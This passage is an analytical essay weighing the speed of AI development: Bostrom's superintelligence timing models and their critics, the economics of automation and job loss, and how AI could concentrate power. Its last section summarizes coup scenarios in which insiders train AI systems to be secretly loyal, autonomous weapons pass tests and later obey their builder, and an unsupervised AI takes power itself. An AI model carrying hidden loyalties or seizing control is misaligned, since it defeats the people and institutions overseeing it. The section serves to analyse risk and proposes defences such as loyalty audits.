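In his first model, the only choices are to launch superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If launching kills everyone with probability x, remaining life expectancy is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years as long as x is below 97%.

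The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀).

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If life also became twice as good, the limit would rise from 97% to almost 99%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

These limits are break-even points for someone who wants as much life as possible and doesn't have the option of waiting for a safer launch. On this view, a small risk of extinction is not enough to justify giving up superintelligence forever, but it doesn't follow that anyone should launch it now.

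### How long to wait for safety

In the second model, safety research removes a fixed proportion of the remaining risk each year, while people continue to die of other causes. It is best to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where r is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and launching becomes best at a risk of about 19%. At that point another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die that year who would otherwise have benefited from a successful launch.

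Slow research does not always justify a long delay. With an initial risk of 50%, the best delay is about nine years if research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and four years if it removes half. If it removes only 1%, launching immediately is best, because waiting would cause more deaths than it prevented.

Bostrom then adds three complications. The first is a 3% discount rate, meaning people care less about a year of life the further away it is. The centuries that superintelligence might add lose most of their value, while the next few decades keep much of theirs, so people should wait longer. The second is the assumption that life after a successful launch is twice as good, so people lose more by waiting. The third is risk aversion. Most people would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and people with such preferences should generally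 wait somewhat longer.

The table shows the best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
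| Life twice as good after launch | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Risk aversion | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

If the initial risk is 50%, even the risk-averse people in the last row launch when it is still about 21%.

Delay also harms some people more than others. The old and the sick may not live to see a later launch, and people whose lives are bad have less to lose from an early one. Bostrom argues that a government that gives extra weight to the worst-off should therefore launch sooner. This might not follow on the "full cup" view, that life beyond about seventy adds little, but he cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

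The argument about the worst-off depends on them receiving the new treatments. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years, and under the first model, an extinction risk of up to 77% would be acceptable. But nine people in ten would be risking death for no extra years, and the poor would probably be among them.

### Fast development and a short pause

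Bostrom advises developing the necessary AI quickly, then pausing before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers cannot yet test the systems that will matter most, but once such a system exists, they can examine it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the safety work. He therefore expects a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns. In his scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% for the next year, and 5% or 10% for five years after that, before slowing to 2%.

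Suppose the system is five years away, the risk is 20% today, and research removes 5% of it annually until then. If developers take the full five years, their best pause is about nine months, and at Bostrom's rates they launch with a risk of about 9.4%. If they could build the system immediately, their best pause would be about 16 months, and they would launch with a risk of about 10.5%. Building it immediately would bring superintelligence about four and a half years earlier and raise the risk at launch by about one percentage point.

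This bargain depends on the size of the windfall, which Bostrom assumes because nobody has had such a system to study. It also depends on the pause happening. Without one, developers who took five years would launch at a risk of about 15.5%, and those who rushed would launch at 20%. Bostrom notes that a leading developer could pause alone only until its rivals caught up, and that any current lead is a few months. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

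The best length of a pause may not be knowable in advance. In another of his models, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, but researchers run safety tests that a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios. It shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 in one scenario and lengthens it from 1.3 years to 3.2 in another. Like Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, this result favors deciding step by step over fixing a date, as long as whoever decides is willing to act on a failed test.

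### A dystopia that people survive

In all these models, a failed launch kills people, but in most of the dystopias that opponents of AI fear, people stay alive. Bostrom does not calculate how much risk of such a dystopia would be tolerable. His method can be extended to do so, but the results are not his.

Suppose that a good launch gives people 1,400 years at today's quality of life, which counts as 1. With probability x, they instead get L years in a dystopia, where each year has quality q. Launching then beats never launching if

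(1 − x) × 1,400 + x × L × q > 40.

As long as Lq is less than 1,400, this is the same as

x < 1,360/(1,400 − Lq).

| Quality of a year in the dystopia | Tolerable probability if people live 1,400 years | Tolerable probability if they live 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | Any | 97% |
| 0 (no better than being dead) | 97% | 97% |
| −1 | 49% | 94% |
| −10 | 9% | 76% |

At −1, a year in the dystopia is as bad as a year today is good. The tolerable probability halves if such a life lasts 1,400 years but hardly changes if it lasts 40. Life-extending medicine, which makes success so attractive, therefore also makes this kind of failure much worse. At −10, the tolerable probability is about 9%, slightly below the median of 10% in the AI Impacts survey, although that 10% includes extinction.

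The first row is harder to accept. A life of 1,400 years at a tenth of today's quality equals 140 years at today's quality, which is more than 40, so even certain dystopia passes the test. A tyranny would pass if it kept its subjects healthy and their lives slightly better than death. Lost freedom counts in this calculation only if it lowers the quality weight, and anyone who would rather die than live under rulers they could never remove must make that weight negative. The comfortable but diminished life is even harder to weigh, because the people living it might report that their lives were excellent.

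A dystopia of this kind also makes it worth waiting longer. In the basic timing model, if research removes 10% of the risk each year, a 1,400-year dystopia at quality −1 lowers the risk at which launching becomes best from 19% to 9%. With an initial risk of 20%, the best delay rises from eight months to about seven years.

### Objections and replies

The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls such a rush toward superintelligence abhorrent. He objects that the calculation counts only people alive today, and that it includes their well-being but largely ignores what they want. The models leave out his own concern for future generations, for example. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also criticizes Bostrom for never mentioning consent,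 and would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence.

Other critics made similar complaints to Bostrom about the paper online. He replied that he does not consider the person-affecting view the whole of ethics, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and so is worth working out. He added that governments do far more for their present citizens than for people who might live in the distant future. Häggström had called this kind of reply a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom publish a case for speed without having to defend it as advice.

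Bostrom states the restriction openly, and the paper's subtitle includes "existing people", but the surgery analogy makes the restriction easy to forget. A patient chooses the operation, and if it fails, the patient's children and country survive. If superintelligence causes human extinction, it kills people who never agreed to the risk and leaves no survivors.

One of the online critics found a disturbing implication in a footnote where Bostrom writes that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. By the first model's standard, killing 97% of people for certain would then be justified if the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the model shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not when it is acceptable, and that there may be moral reasons to treat a deliberate killing differently from allowing technology to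 progress. He also noted that many people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. The critic replied that for anyone who cares at all about future generations, a 97% chance of extinction is even worse than this massacre, because the survivors could have descendants. This is a good reason not to treat the 97% as a moral limit.

Under the model, people would not postpone the launch forever, because the rule is to launch when the risk falls to a certain level, and the risk keeps falling while they wait. This answers another objection, that the people alive next year could repeat the calculation and postpone the launch again.

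Critics also asked why superintelligence should be the only way to avoid an early death. Longevity medicine might succeed without it, and cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, might let some people wait. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer delay, but he said that longevity medicine had advanced slowly and that very few people had signed up for cryonics. In his paper, he considers what would happen if deaths fell sharply just before a launch. In the scenario above, with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. But he never estimates how likely such a fall is, which leaves a large gap in his calculation of the harm from waiting.

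Bostrom also assumes too high a death rate. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. In his models, 2.5% of people die each year, because he gives everyone the same constant risk of dying instead of one that rises with age. Most people die late in life, so fewer would die during a short delay than the models imply. At the real death rate, launching becomes best once the risk from AI falls to about 6%, rather than 19%. If that risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, the best delay is around ten years instead of eight months. Assuming that superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives changes the basic model about as much. Someone who puts the initial risk at 5% would still launch immediately in either case, but Bostrom's shorter delays depend heavily on assumptions that he chose for simplicity.

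In the copy he posted for discussion, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. He also calls it "plausible" there that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise people's life expectancy, but in the copy on his website he calls it "clear".

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom, the founding director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had long emphasized future generations instead. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he showed that even a very long delay in technological development could in theory be best if it made humanity more likely to survive. Such a delay would lose only the time spent waiting, not the entire future that extinction would eliminate.

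There could be so many future people that even a tiny reduction in existential risk would be very valuable. In a 2013 passage that Häggström quotes, Bostrom claimed that lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. By that standard, a one-year delay that results in 62 million deaths is justified if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. If each person who died also lost the chance to live another 1,400 years, or about twenty ordinary lifetimes, the delay would have to lower the risk by about twelve millionths of a percentage point.

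Many people distrust this reasoning because it makes the eight billion people now alive almost irrelevant. One defender of Bostrom's new paper rejected the reasoning on those grounds. But caring about future people does not require counting each of them as much as a living person. Another reader suggested letting people give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. In the basic model, if the risk starts at 50% and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, people who care only about their own years should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32%. If they accept the sacrifice, they can wait almost 22 years, until the risk is about 16%.

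Concern for the future can also count against delay, because civilization faces other threats while it waits, such as engineered diseases and nuclear war. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs this accumulating background danger against the one-off danger of launching superintelligence. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who valued only their own survival should accept higher risks. In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that faster economic growth could improve humanity's long-run chances even if it raised the danger in the short run. A society may become rich enough to build weapons that could destroy it before it is rich enough to spend heavily on safety, and faster growth shortens the time between the two.

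These arguments limit how long people should wait, but they don't show that people should hurry now. As in Gan's model, waiting helps only if safety research removes danger faster than new danger builds up.

### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones considered a different benefit, higher incomes, in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). In his model, as Bostrom summarizes it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

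A simplified example, with numbers that are not Jones's, shows why. Suppose AI raises incomes by 8% a year with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times their annual income. A 1% risk is then as bad as losing 6% of income, so another year of growth is worth the risk. As people become richer, extra income matters less to them compared with staying alive. The planner should stop the AI when a year of life is worth eight times annual income, because the risk then cancels out the gain from growth.

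If every doubling of income brings the same satisfaction, that point comes after 25 years, and the total risk of extinction is 22%. If each doubling brings half as much satisfaction as the one before, it comes after about three years, and the total risk is 3%, even though the technology is equally dangerous. People who already live comfortably may therefore have little reason to risk extinction to become richer, while people in poverty have much more reason to.

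Jones also found that a planner should tolerate much more risk if AI reduces deaths as well. Extra wealth matters less to people as they get richer, but they still want to live longer. Medical benefits are therefore a stronger argument than economic growth for taking a large risk with AI.

### Superintelligence and today's AI

Almost all the lives saved in Bostrom's calculation depend on superintelligence. He doubts that systems just short of it would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. A pause in training new systems would mean going without whatever those systems would have added.

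If a pause in AI training postponed a cure for aging and disease by one year, up to 62 million people might die who would otherwise have been saved. If superintelligence had only a 50% chance of producing the cure, the expected loss would be half that number. But a one-year pause would postpone the cure by less than a year if clinical trials or factories were already the bottleneck.

Slowing the use of today's AI would cause a smaller but more certain loss. Researchers who had to give up AI tools would immediately lose the savings and new projects that even a critic like Williams credits to such tools, whether or not superintelligence ever arrived. But these benefits are evidence that AI makes research cheaper, not that it lengthens lives. Bostrom does not estimate how many lives existing systems save, so his calculation cannot justify every use of AI that a hospital or company might want.

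Specialized AI, such as AlphaFold, can also reduce the harm of delaying superintelligence. Bostrom estimates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would carry no more risk of death than waiting less than ten years does now. People who want a long pause on superintelligence therefore have a good reason to speed up medical AI. If they block both, more people will die during the pause, which will make it harder to justify.

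## Whether job loss justifies slowing automation

Many people who resist AI are worried about their jobs rather than about superintelligence. They object that automation makes society richer at their expense. The usual reply is that the Industrial Revolution also destroyed jobs and left everyone better off. It did benefit people who were alive in 1900, but less clearly those who were working when the machines arrived.

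### Engels' pause

In 1845, Friedrich Engels described English industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, argued that Engels was largely right about the decades before he wrote. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46%, but the average real wage, which is pay adjusted for the cost of living, rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, the real wage grew faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%. In Allen's figures, the real wage did not grow between 1800 and 1830, so someone who started work at 20 in 1800 was 50 before average pay began to improve.

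Allen thinks the new technology explains both the pause in wage growth and its end. New inventions increased the demand for capital, and the yearly return on it rose from about 10% in the late 18th century to more than 20% in the mid-19th. Profits grew from a fifth of national income to over two-fifths. Capitalists saved and invested part of these profits, and once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages rose in line with productivity. If Allen is right, the profits that workers resented also paid for the investment that eventually raised their wages, and a heavy tax on those profits might have prolonged the pause.

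Other historians blame the slow growth of wages on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. If they are right, slowing the machines would have done little for wages. Allen replies that his model reproduces both the pause and the recovery without any of these factors.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, rechecked the figures with newer data because economists had begun to cite Allen in warnings about AI. He lowered the estimated rise in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 from 46% to about 38%. Estimates of the rise in real wages vary more. Allen's own price index gives 18% instead of 12%, Humphries and Weisdorf estimate 35%, and Gregory Clark's figure of 46.5% would mean there was no pause. Neither Allen nor Crafts sees good reason to prefer Clark's figures.

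Crafts and Allen disagree more seriously about how national income was divided. Pay can be measured against the prices of what workers buy or of what they make. The price of British factory goods such as cotton cloth was falling fast, but the price of the food workers had to buy was not. Wage bills could therefore keep pace with the value of output even though workers' living standards did not. By this measure, Crafts finds that labor's share of national income rose slightly, from 55.8% in 1800 to 60.2% in 1860, whereas Allen finds that it fell to 44.4%. Profits also took a larger share, but at the expense of landowners.

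What anyone could have done about the pause depends on which explanation is right. If Allen is right, employers were gaining enough to compensate workers, whereas if Crafts is right, the main problem was slow growth across the economy, which left less to share. Crafts also points out that the population was growing much faster than before. He estimates that in earlier times such growth would have cut real wages by about 25% by 1820, but they rose by 11.6%. The average worker may therefore have been better off with the machines than without them, even during the pause. But we can learn little from an average about people in a dying trade, like the Yorkshire croppers.

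### Gains that come too late

If a technology benefits the descendants of the workers it displaces but not the workers themselves, the descendants have a lot to lose from slowing it. British real wages grew by about 1.3% a year after 1840. If slower mechanization had delayed this growth by a decade, later workers would have earned about an eighth less at any given date.

On a person-affecting view, those later workers don't count, because they did not exist in 1800. A cropper who took this view could have favored delay without inconsistency. Bostrom uses the same view to argue for speed. The view supports whichever course benefits people already alive, so whether that is delay or speed depends on how soon the benefits arrive.

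People who give future generations equal weight will usually favor automation, but they don't have to accept that displaced workers should bear the losses. A government can borrow to support those workers now and leave a richer generation to repay the debt. British workers in 1900 earned more than twice as much as those in 1840 and could have afforded the repayments. Without such an arrangement, the people who lost their living still have a fair complaint, even if later generations are richer.

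### The threshing machine and the riots of 1830

English farm laborers got no such help when they lost their winter work to threshing machines. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times. Between 1830 and 1832, England had more than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest, known as the "Captain Swing" riots.

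*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) tested whether threshing machines had caused the riots. The study identified machines from advertisements in 60 regional newspapers and from agricultural surveys, then compared 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with one. Winter unemployment in 1834 was also higher where the machines had spread, at 7.6% compared with 5.5%. Summer unemployment was no different, as expected if the machines were taking winter work.

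This comparison could mislead, for instance because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with entirely heavy soil had about half as many machines as those with none. The two groups had similar population density, spending on poor relief, and levels of unrest before 1830. But the heavy-soil parishes had far fewer incidents during the Swing riots, and it is hard to see how clay would have reduced unrest except by limiting the number of machines. Caprettini and Voth estimate from this difference that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots.

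That number probably overstates the effect of a single machine. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of them. Each recorded machine therefore represents several unrecorded ones, and the estimate combines their effects. The evidence that machines caused riots is stronger than the evidence for how many they caused.

Unrest also depended on what other options laborers had. In the half of parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the other half. It was also weaker where landowners had enclosed less of the common land, on which laborers had often kept cows or sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive because their soil method does not work well in smaller groups of parishes. Still, the results fit the idea that people are less likely to fight a machine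 if they have another way to support themselves.

The riots do not prove that Britain should have slowed the spread of threshing machines, because cheaper threshing also had benefits that nobody weighed against the laborers' losses. But farmers may also have lost by refusing to share the gains. In a 2017 working paper, Caprettini and Voth reported that the riot areas adopted and patented less new technology for decades afterward, although they left this finding out of the abstract of the published article.

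### A small tax on robots

Many economists would let firms automate as fast as they want and compensate the losers. If a government could identify every loser and pay each the right amount, it would have no reason to slow automation on workers' behalf. Real governments can see what people earn, but not what they would have earned without the machines. They mostly redistribute through income tax, which discourages work. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2019) asks whether a government with these limits should also tax the machines.

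If robots raise high wages and reduce low ones, the government can use the income tax to keep everyone's standard of living where it was. But it must then take more of each extra dollar people earn, so they work less and the tax brings in less money. A firm deciding whether to buy a robot ignores this lost revenue. A tax on robots can make the firm pay for it, just as a pollution tax makes a factory pay for its smoke.

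Costinot and Werning derive a formula for the size of the tax. At each level of the wage distribution, they multiply

τ × (E/R) × ε/(1 + ε) × g

and then add up the results. Here τ is the income tax rate on an extra dollar earned at that level, E is what people at that level earn in total, and R is total spending on robots. The responsiveness of work to pay is ε, and g is the percentage by which wage gaps at that level widen when the number of robots grows by 1%. If robots raised or lowered all wages in proportion, g would be zero and so would the tax. It would also be zero in a country without an income tax, because there would be no revenue to lose.

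For g, they used estimates by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of how industrial robots changed wages in different parts of the United States between 1990 and 2007. The best tax on robots is then 1% if how much people work responds only weakly to pay (ε = 0.1), 2.7% if ε is 0.3, and 3.7% if it is 0.5. According to *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), Werning said they had the ingredients for a large tax and did not know what they would find. He concluded that advocates of a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

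A tax of this size would slow automation only slightly. But the figure is for factory robots in 2007, when the United States had just over one robot per thousand workers. Calculating a tax on AI from it would require knowing how AI changes the gaps between high and low wages.

Costinot and Werning give an example in which the best tax on robots falls as robots spread and inequality grows, even though the government cares only about the worst-off. The tax depends on how much one more robot would widen wage gaps, not on how much existing robots have already widened them. In the example, robots become cheaper and more common, and each additional one affects relative wages less. Inequality keeps rising, but the better response is a higher income tax. This result is for one simple economy, and the tax could rise in another where each new machine widened wage gaps more than the last.

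They also find that improving the technology is always welcome if the government can tax it. If the price of a robot fell by $1,000, the government could raise the tax on each robot by $1,000, so firms would pay the same as before and buy the same number. Nobody's wages would change, and the government would have more money to spend. It might find an even better response, but since this one is available, cheaper robots can't make society worse off.

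Inequality is therefore a reason to tax the use of robots but not to discourage their invention. The same reasoning supports slowing AI's spread through workplaces but not pausing the training of new systems.

### When displaced workers cannot borrow

In Costinot and Werning's model, the government gives up some output for more equality. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) argues that a government should slow automation even if it doesn't care about equality, because firms automate faster than is efficient.

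Job loss may justify slowing automation because displaced workers need time to find new work and can't easily borrow in the meantime. Suppose automating a job now instead of later lowers a worker's income by $10,000 this year and raises it by $11,000 in two years. If she can borrow $10,000 at 3% interest, she comes out ahead, because she will owe about $10,600 when the extra $11,000 arrives. If she has no savings and no credit, she has to live on $10,000 less this year and may reasonably prefer later automation. Firms compare present and future income using the market interest rate, so they don't account for workers who need money much more urgently now.

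Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to the American economy, including wages by occupation since 1980. In the model, automation gets halfway to its final level in 16 years without intervention and in 22 years under the best policy. That policy taxes investment in automation at about 5% at first. The rate rises to 7% over a decade, then falls to roughly zero by the 25th year, when most of the workers who will move have done so. This supports slowing automation while people adjust, but not banning it.

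Beraja and Zorzi estimate that slowing automation benefits displaced workers as much as a permanent 0.80% increase in their consumption would. Other workers lose the equivalent of 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%, because automation makes them richer and slowing it delays those gains. The overall gain is 0.20%. They had estimated 4% in an earlier version of the paper, twenty times as much, so the size of the benefit is much less certain than the reason for it.

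Beraja and Zorzi also calculated that if the government topped up displaced workers' wages instead, it would have to give the average worker about $20,000 to match the benefit of the tax. That is vastly more than the United States budgets for Trade Adjustment Assistance, its program for workers who lose their jobs to imports. They see this as an argument for slowing automation. However, the $20,000 moves from taxpayers to workers, so society as a whole doesn't lose it, while slower automation means that some goods never get made. Which policy wastes more depends largely on how much damage the extra taxes would do and whether a legislature would ever vote for them.

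### What has happened to jobs by 2026

The best-known evidence on AI and employment comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of American workers. Using these records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no sign of widespread job loss up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

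Young people's employment fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of jobs most affected by AI and grew by 10% in the rest, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*. The 19% is the gap between the two groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), not the share of jobs that AI has taken, and nearly half of it comes from growth in the less affected jobs. The gap is still growing. It was 13% or 15% a year earlier, according to press reports, depending on the version of the data.

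Employers seem to be hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing people or cutting pay. The losses are mostly in occupations that rely on knowledge from books and manuals, which language models are also trained on. Employment of experienced workers has grown in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice.

The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Remote work could explain it instead, since many exposed jobs can be done from home and employers may hesitate to hire beginners whom nobody can train in person. Higher interest rates may also have made firms cut back on hiring. InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026), a Greek report on the new results, says that the gap remains after the researchers allow for both explanations, and also when they leave out technology companies and computing jobs. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

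Other findings count against AI as the main cause. InfoCom adds that the gap shrinks when the researchers control for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and that national surveys show smaller differences than the ADP data. A policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research cites similar declines in the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. But these declines began in 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until November of that year, so AI had little time to start them.

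Newsit's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, another Greek report, notes that AI has not produced a general rise in unemployment either. The 19% gap can exist without such a rise because young people who don't get an exposed job may take a different one or stay at university. The absence of a general rise suggests that most of them still have alternatives, unlike a thresher in a parish far from any town.

Some employers attribute deep job cuts to AI. In February 2026, Jack Dorsey announced that his company Block would shrink from 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000 because AI tools meant it needed fewer people, according to AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026). Such announcements are weak evidence about the whole economy, since a company cutting jobs for other reasons may prefer to credit AI.

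Even if AI did cause the whole gap, a tax on AI would be a poor way to close it. The workers in Beraja and Zorzi's model lose the value of skills they already have, whereas beginners are losing the chance to learn skills in the first place. Even without AI, firms have too little incentive to train beginners, because a trained worker can leave for a competitor. A subsidy for hiring and training beginners would address this directly, without penalizing AI in jobs where employment is growing. The case for slowing adoption would become much stronger if experienced workers began to lose their jobs faster than they could find new ones.

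### If nobody compensates the losers

Economists often call a change an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. Suppose a new machine costs 100 workers $20,000 each, or $2 million in total, and saves 100,000 customers $30 each, or $3 million in total. If every customer paid $20 toward compensation, the workers would lose nothing and each customer would still be $10 better off. Without the payment, the machine still makes society $1 million richer, but the workers have no reason to welcome it.

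Both of the models above assume a government that tries to do right by displaced workers. Costinot and Werning's government redistributes through the income tax and spends what it collects on the public. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, workers receive unemployment benefits, and although the government can't fully protect them with payments, it is willing to make everyone else wait for automation to help them. Without a government willing to do right by these workers, neither result can guide policy. Costinot and Werning acknowledge this in the extreme case, writing that if the government cannot intervene and the technology creates even one loser, whether to accept it depends on how one weighs losers against winners, and keeping things as they are may be better.

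A government that refuses to compensate workers is also unlikely to tax robots for their benefit. Only the workers themselves could then slow automation, for example through a union contract. Their aim may be compensation more than delay, as it was for the framework knitters. The 100 workers in the example could reasonably block the machine until the customers paid, and an offer of $20,000 each ought to end the dispute.

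There are two serious objections to letting them do so. The first is that they might demand much more than they had lost, since the customers would be better off paying anything up to $3 million in total. The second is that people lose income all the time because a competitor opens nearby or fashions change, and few of them get compensation or think they have a right to stop it. This second objection is convincing when one shop closes and its staff can find work in another, but it is weaker when a single technology removes the same kind of job everywhere at once, because the people who lose their jobs then compete with each other for whatever work is left.

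Compensating workers who lose their jobs is usually better than slowing automation, since it lets everyone else have the technology. But the compensation has to be available when the jobs disappear. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported that sixteen Nobel laureates had joined economists and AI researchers in a call to prepare for AI's economic transformation. Until such preparations lead to payments, workers can reasonably value a promise of compensation less than a job.

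### If AI replaces most labor

All this assumes that displaced workers can eventually find other work. Beraja and Zorzi's case for slowing automation depends on this assumption, because a worker wants to borrow only if she expects to earn more later. If AI could do every job she might move to, a slower transition would give her a few more years of wages but wouldn't help her adjust to a new occupation. The delay might still be worth having, particularly for someone close to retirement.

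Costinot and Werning's formula also becomes less useful. It sets the robot tax by the income-tax revenue lost to robots. When people earn little compared with what firms spend on machines, there is little revenue left to lose, so the formula would give a low tax just when workers needed help most. Competition in their model also drives the profits of robot makers to zero, so all the inequality is between workers with different wages. Many people fear instead that income will move from workers to the owners of AI, as Allen thinks it moved to factory owners. The 1% to 3.7% tax was not designed for that problem, which would require a government to tax profits or own part of the companies.

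The recovery from Engels' pause may not repeat either. Wages eventually rose because the new machines still needed people, so growing investment made workers more productive. If AI systems can do the remaining work too, further investment may buy more AI without making workers more productive.

The commentary in AI Frontiers is more hopeful, arguing that workers could benefit even if AI displaces most jobs. This is possible in principle. If only people could do some kinds of work, and AI made everything else cheap, that work could become very valuable and wages for it could rise. People without jobs might also live well on a share of the profits. But the higher wages depend on what AI turns out to be unable to do, and the income from profits depends on the owners continuing to share them.

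This gives workers a reason to want delay that neither model includes. While they can still strike, they can use that power to obtain something that would outlast their jobs, such as a legal right to part of the income from AI. A few extra years would be valuable if they used them for this, but if they only protected their present jobs, they would face the same problem later with less power to solve it.

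## How fast AI development could concentrate control

When employers stop needing workers, the power those workers had passes to whoever owns or commands the machines. If that happened everywhere, control could become concentrated. Writers who fear this describe three ways it could happen: a small group might seize power outright, governments and companies might lose their reason to look after the public, or institutions might drift away from human interests without anyone intending it. The speed of AI development affects each of these differently, and slower progress might not prevent the drift at all.

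### A coup without soldiers

A would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials, and they can refuse to cooperate. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check, even in an established democracy. The most direct way is for a head of government or a general to replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Alternatively, someone inside an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal to them. An army could then test a fleet of autonomous weapons, find nothing wrong and deploy them, and the weapons would later obey the person who built them. A few people in a company or a government might also have sole use of AI that far surpasses humans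 at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion. They could use it to gain power gradually until nobody could stop them.

Faster AI progress turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the difficulty of the tasks AI models could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, though it cautions that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. At that rate, a developer three months ahead of its rivals has models that can manage tasks about 1.35 times as difficult. If AI took over much of the research and the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would mean tasks eight times as difficult. Nobody knows what ratio would be enough to overpower a state, but faster progress could make an otherwise harmless lead decisive. It also gives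 legislatures less time to write rules before armies start buying the systems.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI models for secret loyalties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty cannot capture them all. A commenter on the forum LessWrong pointed out that coup plotters would also have to trust the AI. They couldn't easily have people supervise it, since the plan is to do without people, so a system with its own aims could take power for itself. This might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would expose everyone to the risks of both a coup and an AI takeover.

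The plan also requires AI that can do the physical work of an army. Until robots can guard a building or repair a power line, the people who do these jobs can still refuse.

### The intelligence curse

Control could become concentrated without a coup if governments and companies stop needing the public. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) start from the bleak view that powerful institutions treat people well for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten their rulers' hold on power by voting or revolting. AI that replaces labor would end the first reason and might weaken the second.

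In their account, companies that bought laptops for their analysts still needed the analysts. But suppose an AI system does a junior analyst's job faster and better for $10,000 a year, at most a fifth of what the analyst costs. The company would stop hiring beginners, because that is easier than firing people, and would eliminate more senior jobs as the systems improve. A company that refused to do this would lose business to competitors.

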